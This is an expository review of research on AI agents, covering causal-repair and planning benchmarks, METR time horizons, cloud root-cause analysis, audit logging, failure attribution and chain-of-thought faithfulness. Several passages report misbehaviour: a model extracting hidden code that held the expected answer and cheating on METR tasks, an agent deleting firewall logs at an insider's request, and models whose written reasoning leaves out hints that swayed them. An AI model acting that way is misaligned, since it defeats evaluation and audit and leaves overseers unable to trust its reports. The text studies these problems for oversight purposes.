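No model repaired more than 6% of the worlds with two independent causes or a hidden subgroup. There were six worlds of each kind, each run three times, so Astra's 6% is one success in 18 attempts. Opus wrote the exact policy for the subgroup three times but each time left out the fix for the other cause. Hospitals should probably worry most about these worlds, because patients often have two problems at once and a treatment that suits one group can hurt another.

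### Where the investigations stopped

Chen and colleagues could grade every experiment as if it were the agent's final answer, which let them trace how far each investigation got. The figures below are percentages of worlds in each model's first run.

| Step reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested a true lever on its own | 94 | 91 | 59 | 57 |
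| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89 | 87 | 44 | 54 |
| Ran a working fix | 50 | 44 | 39 | 6 |
| Recommended a working fix | 50 | 50 | 39 | 2 |
| Also explained it correctly | 41 | 43 | 17 | 2 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always found a lever and moved it the right way. Their failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose, which looks more like a failure of search than of causal understanding. Opus stopped earlier. In the confounded and filtered worlds, the recorded correlation can point the wrong way, so an agent that trusts it will move the lever in the harmful direction. After running a working fix, agents recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

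Opus's acceptance rose from 17% to 30% when it could run 30 experiments instead of 15. More memory also helped some models. In the standard test, an agent sees only its latest result and its notes from the turn before. With the full conversation history instead, Astra's acceptance rose from 41% to 56%, and that of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, rose from 4% to 19%. Opus found working fixes in 52% of worlds instead of 39%, but its explanations hardly improved. Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear change. These are single runs, and Sol's acceptance ranged from 22% to 43% across three runs of the standard test, so the exact gains are uncertain. However, Astra never got above 48% without the history, and keeping it is an easy change.

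The researchers also wrote a simple procedure that uses no language model. It measures the system once, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the dose of the best one or two. It found a working fix in 51% of the sampled worlds, compared with 53% for Astra. Across all 540 worlds, it found one in 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Opus. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because the procedure keeps all its data, and Astra reached 65% when it had its full history. The procedure also provides little explanation, and it never repaired a world with competing causes or a hidden subgroup. It would still be sensible to try first on a fault that probably has one cause.

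### When someone else poses the question

The second part of ACED gives the agent a question instead of requiring it to work out what to ask. The question names the decision, such as which screening policy would detect a disorder sooner without producing more false positives, and the agent has four turns to gather data and answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored up to 0.94 on the main set of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 0.90. On simpler yes-or-no questions, nine of the 17 models reached at least 0.96. Gemini almost never repaired a failing system, so an agent can be good at answering causal questions and still be poor at working out which question to ask.

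The two parts also differ in their time limits and kinds of data, so the contrast between them isn't a clean measure of question-finding. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored only 0.41 to 0.77 on the posed questions, depending on the program around it. Models guessing without any data scored 0.38 to 0.58 on a larger set of similar tasks. Decisions with a safety condition, like the screening example, were the hardest for every agent design.

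Some of the errors do look like failures of reasoning. Chen and colleagues had a model mark each turn in which the agent had made the right comparison on adequate data. In about a third of the failed attempts with no turn limit, the agent had made such a comparison but still answered wrongly. For the repair worlds, the researchers say it would take further controlled experiments to tell how much of the failure came from causal reasoning, statistics or search.

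Synthetic worlds cannot show how an agent would perform in a hospital. ACED's results may be too pessimistic because it deliberately makes expert knowledge useless, whereas an agent in a hospital could use the fact that antibiotics treat infections. In other respects its worlds are easier than real ones, because measurements have no errors, nothing changes over time, and the agent can try any setting on 400 fresh units without needing anyone's consent. Chen and colleagues warn against treating success in these worlds as evidence that an agent is ready for use.

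### Working from records alone

Hospitals often can't experiment freely, so an agent will have to work from records and notice when they are not enough. Leban and colleagues test this in CausalDS by giving the agent an invented story and a table of data. The agent must either estimate an effect or decline because the data can't settle the question. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation erodes the soil. How easily water drains through the soil affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it. The same problem would arise in the drug example if the records left out severity.

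All twelve agents recovered the causal diagram from the stories almost perfectly, but they differed widely in how well they judged whether the question could be answered from the data. The most common reasoning error was to claim an answer that the diagram doesn't support, usually because of an instrument. An instrument is a variable, like the subsidy, that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Models that answered nearly every answerable question declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. On the more realistic of two exams, GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the right-or-wrong tasks, which include decisions to decline, and the next best model passed 81%.

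CausalDS also separates statistics from causal reasoning more clearly than ACED does. The agents had to give a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but on both exams the ranges missed it more than 5% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the range was in the right place but too narrow. On the harder exam, where noisy measurements replace some of the variables, Astra again had the best pass rate but ranked fourth overall, largely because of its ranges. A hospital could use standard statistical software to calculate the ranges, but the software wouldn't detect that severity is missing from the record.

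Researchers who can't run an experiment also have to choose a comparison that isolates the effect. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models the setting, policy and aim of 744 published social-science studies and asked for a full study design. A good answer might compare the change in school results in a region that adopted a policy with the change in a region that didn't, and state the assumption that results in the two regions would have followed parallel trends without the policy. GPT-5.1 did best, with an overall score of 0.578, and picked the right type of statistical model 49.3% of the time. Dividing the work among several agents, some of which checked the others, raised scores by up to 25.1%. The grader compares each design with the published one, so a different but sound design probably loses marks, and the scores may be somewhat too low.

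### What-if questions in text

Other researchers test causal reasoning on text alone, which avoids most problems with search and memory. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains a multiple-choice question at each of Pearl's levels for 4,145 short passages. The paper illustrates the levels with three questions about a patient whose blocked artery has deprived his heart of blood: what caused this, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether he would have suffered less damage if they had found the blockage at the first screening.

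Gemini3-Pro answered 93.5% of the first kind correctly, 81.9% of the second and 73.1% of the third. People scored 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0%, a much smaller drop at each level. Gemini3-Flash's most common mistake on questions about stated causes was to pick a true but irrelevant fact from the passage, while half of its mistakes on counterfactual questions were statements with no basis in the passage. Li and colleagues had removed cases that models could solve without the passage, so background knowledge was little help.

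These results are less relevant to hospitals than the medical example suggests. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) notes that METER's passages come largely from Wikipedia and news, and that multiple-choice questions may let models take shortcuts. The interventions are also only described in text, and nobody changes a real system to test the predictions. In addition, the models tested in METER are older than the best ones in ACED.

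In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open questions without answer options, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. No one knows the right answers, so the researchers judged whether each causal step was supported within the response and whether the response covered the mechanisms and limits the question called for. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62 out of 100. Among weak responses, the most common fault for every model was a causal gap, where the response jumps to a plausible consequence without the steps that would lead there.

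This scoring measures how coherent a story is, so a false story can still score well. That limits its value for an incident review, where investigators need to know whether a faster alarm would have prevented the harm.

### Finding the root cause of an outage

Of these tasks, root cause analysis is the closest to work that operators already do. When a large software system fails, one faulty component sets off errors in others, and engineers trace the fault through measurements, logs and records of calls between programs. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (2026), Kim, Park and colleagues ran five models on 335 such incidents from telecom, banking and online-market systems. An agent had to identify the faulty component, when the fault began and why. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got all three right in 12.5% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 3.9%.

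The researchers then used another AI model to look for twelve kinds of mistake in the 1,675 runs, and checked its classifications themselves. A run could contain several. In 71% of runs the agent read a meaning into the data that wasn't there, and in 64% it skipped a relevant component or measurement. In 40% it mistook a symptom for the cause, the only plainly causal mistake on the list. In 23% it looked at the wrong time window, often because of a time-zone mix-up. Memory also played a part. One half of the agent planned the investigation and the other wrote the code, and the planner couldn't see the history, so it sometimes repeated an instruction that had already failed.

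Better prompts solved only part of the problem. When Kim and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to state a hypothesis for each type of measurement, it searched more widely but misread what it found about as often as before. Passing the full code and output between the two halves reduced communication failures by up to 15 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the agent's design is the main bottleneck, because five different models made the same mistakes under it. That doesn't quite follow, since a weakness common to all language models of that generation would have produced the same pattern.

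A better test is to keep the model the same and change the program around it. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this by comparing five published root-cause agents, including the one Kim and colleagues had studied, with three simple set-ups that let the model decide what to examine. Across 90 incidents and three mid-priced models, the simple set-ups named a faulty component first in 65% to 77% of cases, compared with 16% to 53% for the published agents. In one incident, a shopping-cart service was returning errors because the inventory service behind it was refusing connections. The evidence was a line in the cart's log that appeared 43 times before the failure and 609 times during it. An agent with a fixed procedure that skips the logs would miss that line and might well name the cart service as the cause.

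So the design matters a great deal, as Kim and colleagues argued, but so does the model. In Bi and colleagues' tests of the simple set-ups, two weaker models scored 60% to 71%, and three stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra, scored 74% to 87%. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 12.5%, because naming the component is much easier than also getting the time and the reason right.

An agent can also name the right component after a poor investigation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another test of root-cause agents, describes agents that named the right component and cause without collecting evidence for either. It also describes agents that found useful evidence but misread it, or kept following a lead after their own results had weakened it.

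## Can agents plan and finish long tasks?

An agent may need dozens of steps to trace an outage, or to arrange a patient's discharge or a week of maintenance on a power line. It first has to plan, which means choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal within constraints, and then carry out the plan while conditions change. The appointment agent's plan was reasonable given the information it had, but it failed at the last step because the referral had expired. An agent that plans well can still handle such a surprise badly.

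### How errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task without a mistake about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, that rises to about 90%. A small improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore turn an agent that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually succeeds.

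The steps in a real task aren't independent, because an agent can repair its earlier mistakes or build on them. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right. To do this it needs a record of what it has done, which may be partly why GPT-6 Astra repaired more of ACED's simulated systems when it kept its full history. But if the appointment agent opens the record of another patient with the same name and doesn't notice, it can do everything afterwards correctly and still move the wrong person's appointment.

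### The dispute over planning

Computer scientists have written planning programs for decades. They usually state the problems in a notation called the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file lists the actions, with the conditions each requires and the changes it makes, and another gives the starting situation and the goal. In a hospital, the action "book a follow-up" might require a valid referral and a free slot. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal, and a separate program can check that every step is allowed.

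Language models used to be bad at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) describe a series of studies in which models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning problems. Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a benchmark whose block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. Early models failed almost completely when researchers replaced the meaningful names in the problems with random strings, although the problems were otherwise the same. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group built PlanBench, argued that language models cannot plan by themselves and should propose plans for other software to check. In mid-2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) still contrasted the guaranteed plans of classical planners with the strong but inconsistent performance of models.

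Corrêa and colleagues then generated a much harder test of 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight types from a 2023 planning competition. The block-stacking problems had up to 477 blocks, and some needed more than 1,000 moves. The models worked without tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The strongest, Scorpion Maidu, had won one of the competition's tracks.

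| Problem type (45 of each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restacking blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 |
| Making and serving sandwiches | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 |
| Running lifts | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| Pushing boxes in a maze | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
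| Collecting and using spanners | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 |
| Delivering packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 |
| All 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so progress has been recent and very fast. GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift problem. An agent with an independent 1% chance of error at each step would complete that many steps without an error about once in 35 million attempts.

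Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were scrambled, while GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. Gemini sometimes recognised a familiar puzzle under the scrambled names, which may have helped it. However, it never recognised the sandwich, lift, rover or spanner problems and still solved only seven fewer of them, so recall can't explain much of that result.

So the claim that language models can't plan no longer holds, but their plans still need checking, as Kambhampati advises. Gemini produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems. The models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in the spanner problems. Gemini solved only about half as many rover problems, in which several vehicles divide up a set of tasks, as the classical planner did. Sending out a utility's repair crews is probably more like the rover problems. The test also accepted any valid plan, however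 inefficient. Classical planners remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and they often need only seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Time horizons

None of these problems changes while the agent is working on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures whether agents can finish whole jobs, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent takes, which is usually much less time than a person needs.

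The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time, t. If h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, it can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's summary that the best public models in early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. This eightfold gap corresponds to β = 2/3. On the same curve, an agent would reach 90% success only on tasks of about 27 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than a minute. The 99% figure comes only from the formula. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Still, a hospital considering the 12-hour figure should know that the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises.

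If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1). Metavert puts the actual ratio at roughly four to ten, so errors don't simply accumulate at a fixed rate. Differences between tasks probably explain much of this. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only sometimes.

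METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The exact lengths of the horizons are much less certain than this growth rate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

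In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

By the middle of 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's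 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

### Tasks from real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents used by the company's own researchers and working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

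Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46%. Over the same months, success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. If a task twice as long were the same as two shorter ones in a row, success should fall from 46% to about 21%, well below the 35% that OpenAI reports. The agents may recover from many of their mistakes, or researchers may hand over long tasks only when they expect them to work.

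The commentator Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the benchmark trends. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates 80% horizons from a general index of model capability and compares them with the companies' internal figures. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on research tasks of about 12 minutes.

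The comparison is probably too harsh, because some delegated tasks may be impossible, an objection Naam also discusses. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect agent could complete only 80% of them. But hospitals and utilities will also delegate some badly specified tasks, so the lower figure may be closer to what they would see. Models also fell short in tests at the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the group's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

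### What a success rate leaves out

A failed run in METR's tests wastes only some computing time. Hospital staff can correct a wrong appointment, but they can't take back a dose that a patient has swallowed or a test result that the agent sent to the wrong family. An agent that works by trial and error may do well on software tasks but be dangerous in a hospital.

Feedback is also scarcer. An agent that writes a program can run it, see it crash and fix it, which helps stop errors from accumulating. The appointment agent gets no such signal when it books the wrong type of visit. Success rates on software probably overstate how well the same agent would do on work like booking appointments. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

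Some limits must never be broken, such as a maximum dose or a power grid's security limits. An agent that stays within such a limit on 99.9% of steps still has about a 10% chance of breaking it in 100 steps. An automatic score can miss the violation if the agent reaches its goal. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours to be illegitimate. In one of METR's (2026) tests, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model cheated so often that its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

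### Checking the plan first

Given these limits, it makes sense to check a plan with ordinary software before the agent acts on it. In the simplest design, which Kambhampati recommended, the model proposes a plan, a checker reports any step that breaks a rule, and the model tries again. A checker also lets an operator combine different planners safely. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, an operator who ran both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu and kept whichever plan passed would have solved at least 279 of the 360 problems, compared with 245 for Gemini alone and 234 for Scorpion Maidu alone.

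Other designs give the classical planner a larger part. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) describes a system that divides a large problem into smaller ones and combines the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 with a classical planner. It solved more than 95% of problems in three of the four types tested and did better than five other methods, although dividing the problem made some of the plans worse. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), the model instead writes a program that solves a whole class of problems and is meant to produce only valid plans. These programs performed about as well as classical planners on easy types of problem. This approach might suit a hospital because engineers can inspect one program more easily than thousands of separate plans.

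All these designs need someone to write the rules down first. The puzzles come with a complete description of every action, but a hospital's rules are scattered across policies, software settings and the habits of its clerks. If the description says that a general follow-up needs no referral but omits that it lasts only ten minutes, the checker will approve the booking that leaves the surgeon too little time. An approval can also go out of date. A plan to take a power line out of service may pass in the morning and be unsafe by the afternoon because another line has failed, so the agent has to resubmit the plan whenever conditions change.

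## Can anyone establish what an agent did, and why?

Suppose the appointment agent books the wrong type of visit for the knee patient, and the hospital finds out only when she arrives. An auditor would want to know what the agent did, what reason it gave and what caused it to act that way. The booking system's records can show that the agent changed the visit type, and when. The agent's written reasoning may include "a general follow-up is suitable for this patient". But neither shows whether the agent would have handled the call properly if the error message had been clearer. In Pearl's terms, this is a counterfactual question, and the best evidence comes from changing the message and running the agent again.

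### Why agents are hard to audit

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies included a chapter on accountability in their guidance on agents. One problem they describe is that an agent can start extra tasks, create other agents to do them and delegate work down a chain that its operators can't see. For example, a clerk who asks one agent for a refund may set several others to work without knowing it.

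Logs also grow too large to read easily, because they contain long stretches of reasoning and a lot of repeated text. If an agent takes 50 steps, each step adds 1,000 words, and the model rereads everything so far before each step, a full log of its inputs comes to about 1.2 million words, of which only 50,000 are new.

Some actions may not appear in the log because tools can run outside the part of the system the organisation monitors. A hospital might log its agent's request to a vendor's booking tool and the tool's reply, but not which records the tool read or changed in between.

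Rerunning the agent with an identical prompt may not reproduce the mistake either. The agencies attribute this to randomness in the model, differences in its context, and changes in the surrounding systems. An agent that fails only occasionally, like Agent B, may pass several reruns in a row.

### What an audit log should hold

An audit log is a protected record of what an agent did, when, under which identity and with what permission. Most of the entries below follow the agencies' recommendations. The log must also include the agent's exact configuration, because an investigator can't rerun the agent without it.

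| Entry | What an auditor can check with it |
| --- | --- |
| Time and order of every step | Whether the agent checked the caller's identity before opening her record |
| The agent's own identity, and who gave it the task | Which person or agent started the chain |
| Permissions, and any change to them | Whether the agent was allowed to act |
| Everything the model received at each step | What the agent could have known |
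| Everything it produced, including written reasoning | What it said it was doing |
| Each tool call, with its contents and result | What it asked other systems to do |
| What it read from and wrote to memory | Whether an old error came back |
| Model version, instructions and tools | Whether a rerun uses the same agent |
| Human approvals and refusals | What the approver saw and decided |

Recorded inputs help an investigation a great deal, though a hospital may be tempted to leave them out because they take up the most space. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs together with everything the models had received. An AI model found the step responsible for the failure in 28% of cases when it read the complete records, and in 16% when it read only the agents' outputs.

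The agent must not be able to write to its own log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. An agent could also delete a log without a malicious request, for example to free up disk space. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete one.

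Software other than the agent therefore has to keep the record. Chen and colleagues did this without changing the agent, using a program that sits between the agent and the model and copies everything that passes between them. The agencies also recommend comparing what an agent reports with the logs of other systems. If the agent reports a booking that the booking system never received, the comparison reveals the discrepancy without anyone interpreting the agent's reasoning.

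### A payment to the wrong account

The agencies describe a scenario in which several agents work together to approve a payment or update a record, and the result is wrong. As an invented example, suppose a hospital owes $4,800 to a supplier that has changed banks. The invoice shows the new account, but the hospital's files contain both the old account and the new one. A planning agent requests the supplier's bank details from a retrieval agent, which returns the old account, and an execution agent pays the money into it.

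| Log | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning agent | It asked for "the supplier's bank details" without specifying the current ones | Whether a clearer request would have helped |
| Retrieval agent | Its search found two accounts and it passed on the old one | Why it chose that one |
| Execution agent | It had the invoice, wrote "account verified" and sent the payment | Whether it compared the two account numbers |
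| Payment system | The money left at 14:02 under the execution agent's identity | Who or what chose the account |

If the retrieval agent's log contained only its output, the auditor wouldn't know that the search had found two accounts. It would look as though the hospital had never recorded the supplier's new bank, and the hospital might blame a clerk.

Even with complete logs, two careful investigators could blame different agents. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a set of long failed runs, attributes each failure to the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that no agent later repaired. An instruction from one agent to another counts as that step only if it already contained the error. The planning agent's request was vague but not wrong, so the retrieval agent is probably at fault under this rule. Chen and colleagues treat a mistake as recoverable while a later agent still has the job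 of catching it. If the hospital had told the execution agent to check accounts against invoices, that agent would be at fault under their rule. A hospital should probably choose its rule before an incident, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

### How researchers test failure attribution

Failure attribution means finding the step or component that caused an agent's failure. The most widely used test is Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents that answer questions using the web and other tools. Experts read the record of each run and marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of these cases, a developer could not reliably find the cause, because Who&When contains only the agents' outputs.

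*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tried to improve on earlier methods by examining how errors spread. A model first lists every suspicious step, including small slips. It then links step A to a later step B only if it judges that B wouldn't have happened without A and that A was enough to cause B. It uses these links to propose a decisive error.

The method then examines the steps linked to that proposal. It asks a model to predict how the run would have ended if the first i steps had been correct, and measures how similar the predicted answer is to the right one, S(i). The value of correcting step i is the improvement it adds:

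ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

In one run, the agents had to find a missing character in a short computer program. At step 8, an agent returned an incomplete description of the programming language. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed it on without checking it, and at step 12 a third agent made up an answer. The method attributed the failure to step 12 because correcting that step was predicted to help most. The other agents could still have looked up the rest of the description, but an invented answer was hard for them to detect.

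*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) followed in October with a method called EMFA. It traces information backward from the wrong answer and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Its accuracy on the short runs fell from 50% to 33% without the loop search. The table shows how often each method identified the exact step.

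| Method | 126 short runs (about 9 steps) | 58 long runs (about 52 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| DCFA, average of six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
| DCFA, best model for each set | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |

The comparison is not quite fair to EMFA, because only DCFA receives the right answer to the original question. Investigators often know what should have happened, as in the payment case, but not always. Wang and colleagues also advertise an improvement of "up to 8.27%" over earlier methods, but this figure is the average of their gains over the best earlier method on the two sets, which were 12.5 and 4.0 percentage points.

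Finding the responsible agent is easier. EMFA identified it in 67% of the short runs and 74% of the long ones. In the payment case, knowing that the retrieval agent was at fault would help, but the hospital would still have to work out which of that agent's steps to fix. Neither paper tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current accuracy may be higher. However, EMFA did better with the old GPT-4o than with three newer open-weight models, so newer models aren't always better at this.

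### Doubts about the labels

Experts have to guess what would have happened if a step had been correct. Some researchers avoid this guesswork by creating the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. *AgenTracer* also uses planted errors, along with reruns in which the researchers change a step. Researchers know where planted errors are, but these may be easier or harder to find than the errors agents make by themselves.

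Another approach is to label failed runs by a vote among AI models. *ReCast* (2026) used three models to label 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, two agreed on 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384. A method trained on these labels may learn to repeat mistakes that all three models made.

A more basic problem is that a failure may have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replays to check 596 failed customer-service runs for an action that made the goal unreachable. They found such an action in only 66 runs. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible. By convention, such failures are labelled near the end of the run, so a rule that always names the last step can score well without using the run's content. On the benchmarks they examined, it was right between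 67% and 96% of the time.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that the poor results reflect bad tests more than weak models. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. A test that accepts only one step per run would therefore count many reasonable answers as wrong. When the researchers ran each model three times and ranked the steps by how often it named them, the rankings agreed with the experts' marks much better than chance. On the hand-built systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement.

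This is a fair criticism of single-label tests, but agreement with experts doesn't show that a model has found the cause, because the experts were reading transcripts too. The experts might also have agreed more often under a stricter rule. Chen and colleagues defined what counted as a decisive step and asked annotators to choose one, and the annotators' agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

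### Running the agent again

Patterns in a collection of failures can mislead an investigator, as the raw death rates can in the drug example. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from a collection of attacks on agents. Replies from online services carried the harmful instructions in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the test cases that the researchers could classify. The high share among successful attacks may therefore only reflect how the test's designers chose the cases, rather than any special danger in such replies.

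Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should prove it by experiment. The investigator restores the system to the moment before the failure, changes only the suspected cause and lets the agent continue. In the payment case, the hospital could do this on a test copy so that no real money moves. Suppose the payment goes to the old account in six of ten runs with the original request, but in none of ten when the planning agent asks for the "current" bank details. The vague request was very probably a cause, but not necessarily the only one, because an instruction to compare the account with the invoice might also have prevented the error.

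A restored system can behave differently from the original, and comparing restored copies with one another may not reveal the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated system whose tools failed at random, and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls would fail. Once they saved that too, all the copies matched the original.

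The final outcome was the same in every case, so the differences might not have mattered to an auditor who cared only about the result. The test also used a fixed procedure instead of an AI model. A hospital that rents its model from a company may be unable to repeat the model's random choices exactly, in which case it would have to compare many runs with and without the change.

Reruns have so far helped automated methods only a little. In tests by Chen and colleagues, reruns raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3% to 33.3%, though the method mostly changed one step at a time.

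### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was often longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

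In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, and separately asked the question the other way round. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers found such unfaithful patterns in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length first. The same Claude model looks unreliable in the Anthropic test and almost perfect in this one. Part of the difference is that the Anthropic test counted only cases where something had swayed the model, while this one counted ordinary questions, on which a model may seldom be swayed.

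METR replied to the pessimistic reading in 2025 by repeating the hint test with more complicated hints. When a model could use a hint only by working through it in writing, the work almost always appeared in its reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence of a long calculation than of a quick preference. In the payment case, an auditor could place some trust in a worked comparison of the two account numbers, but very little in the words "account verified".

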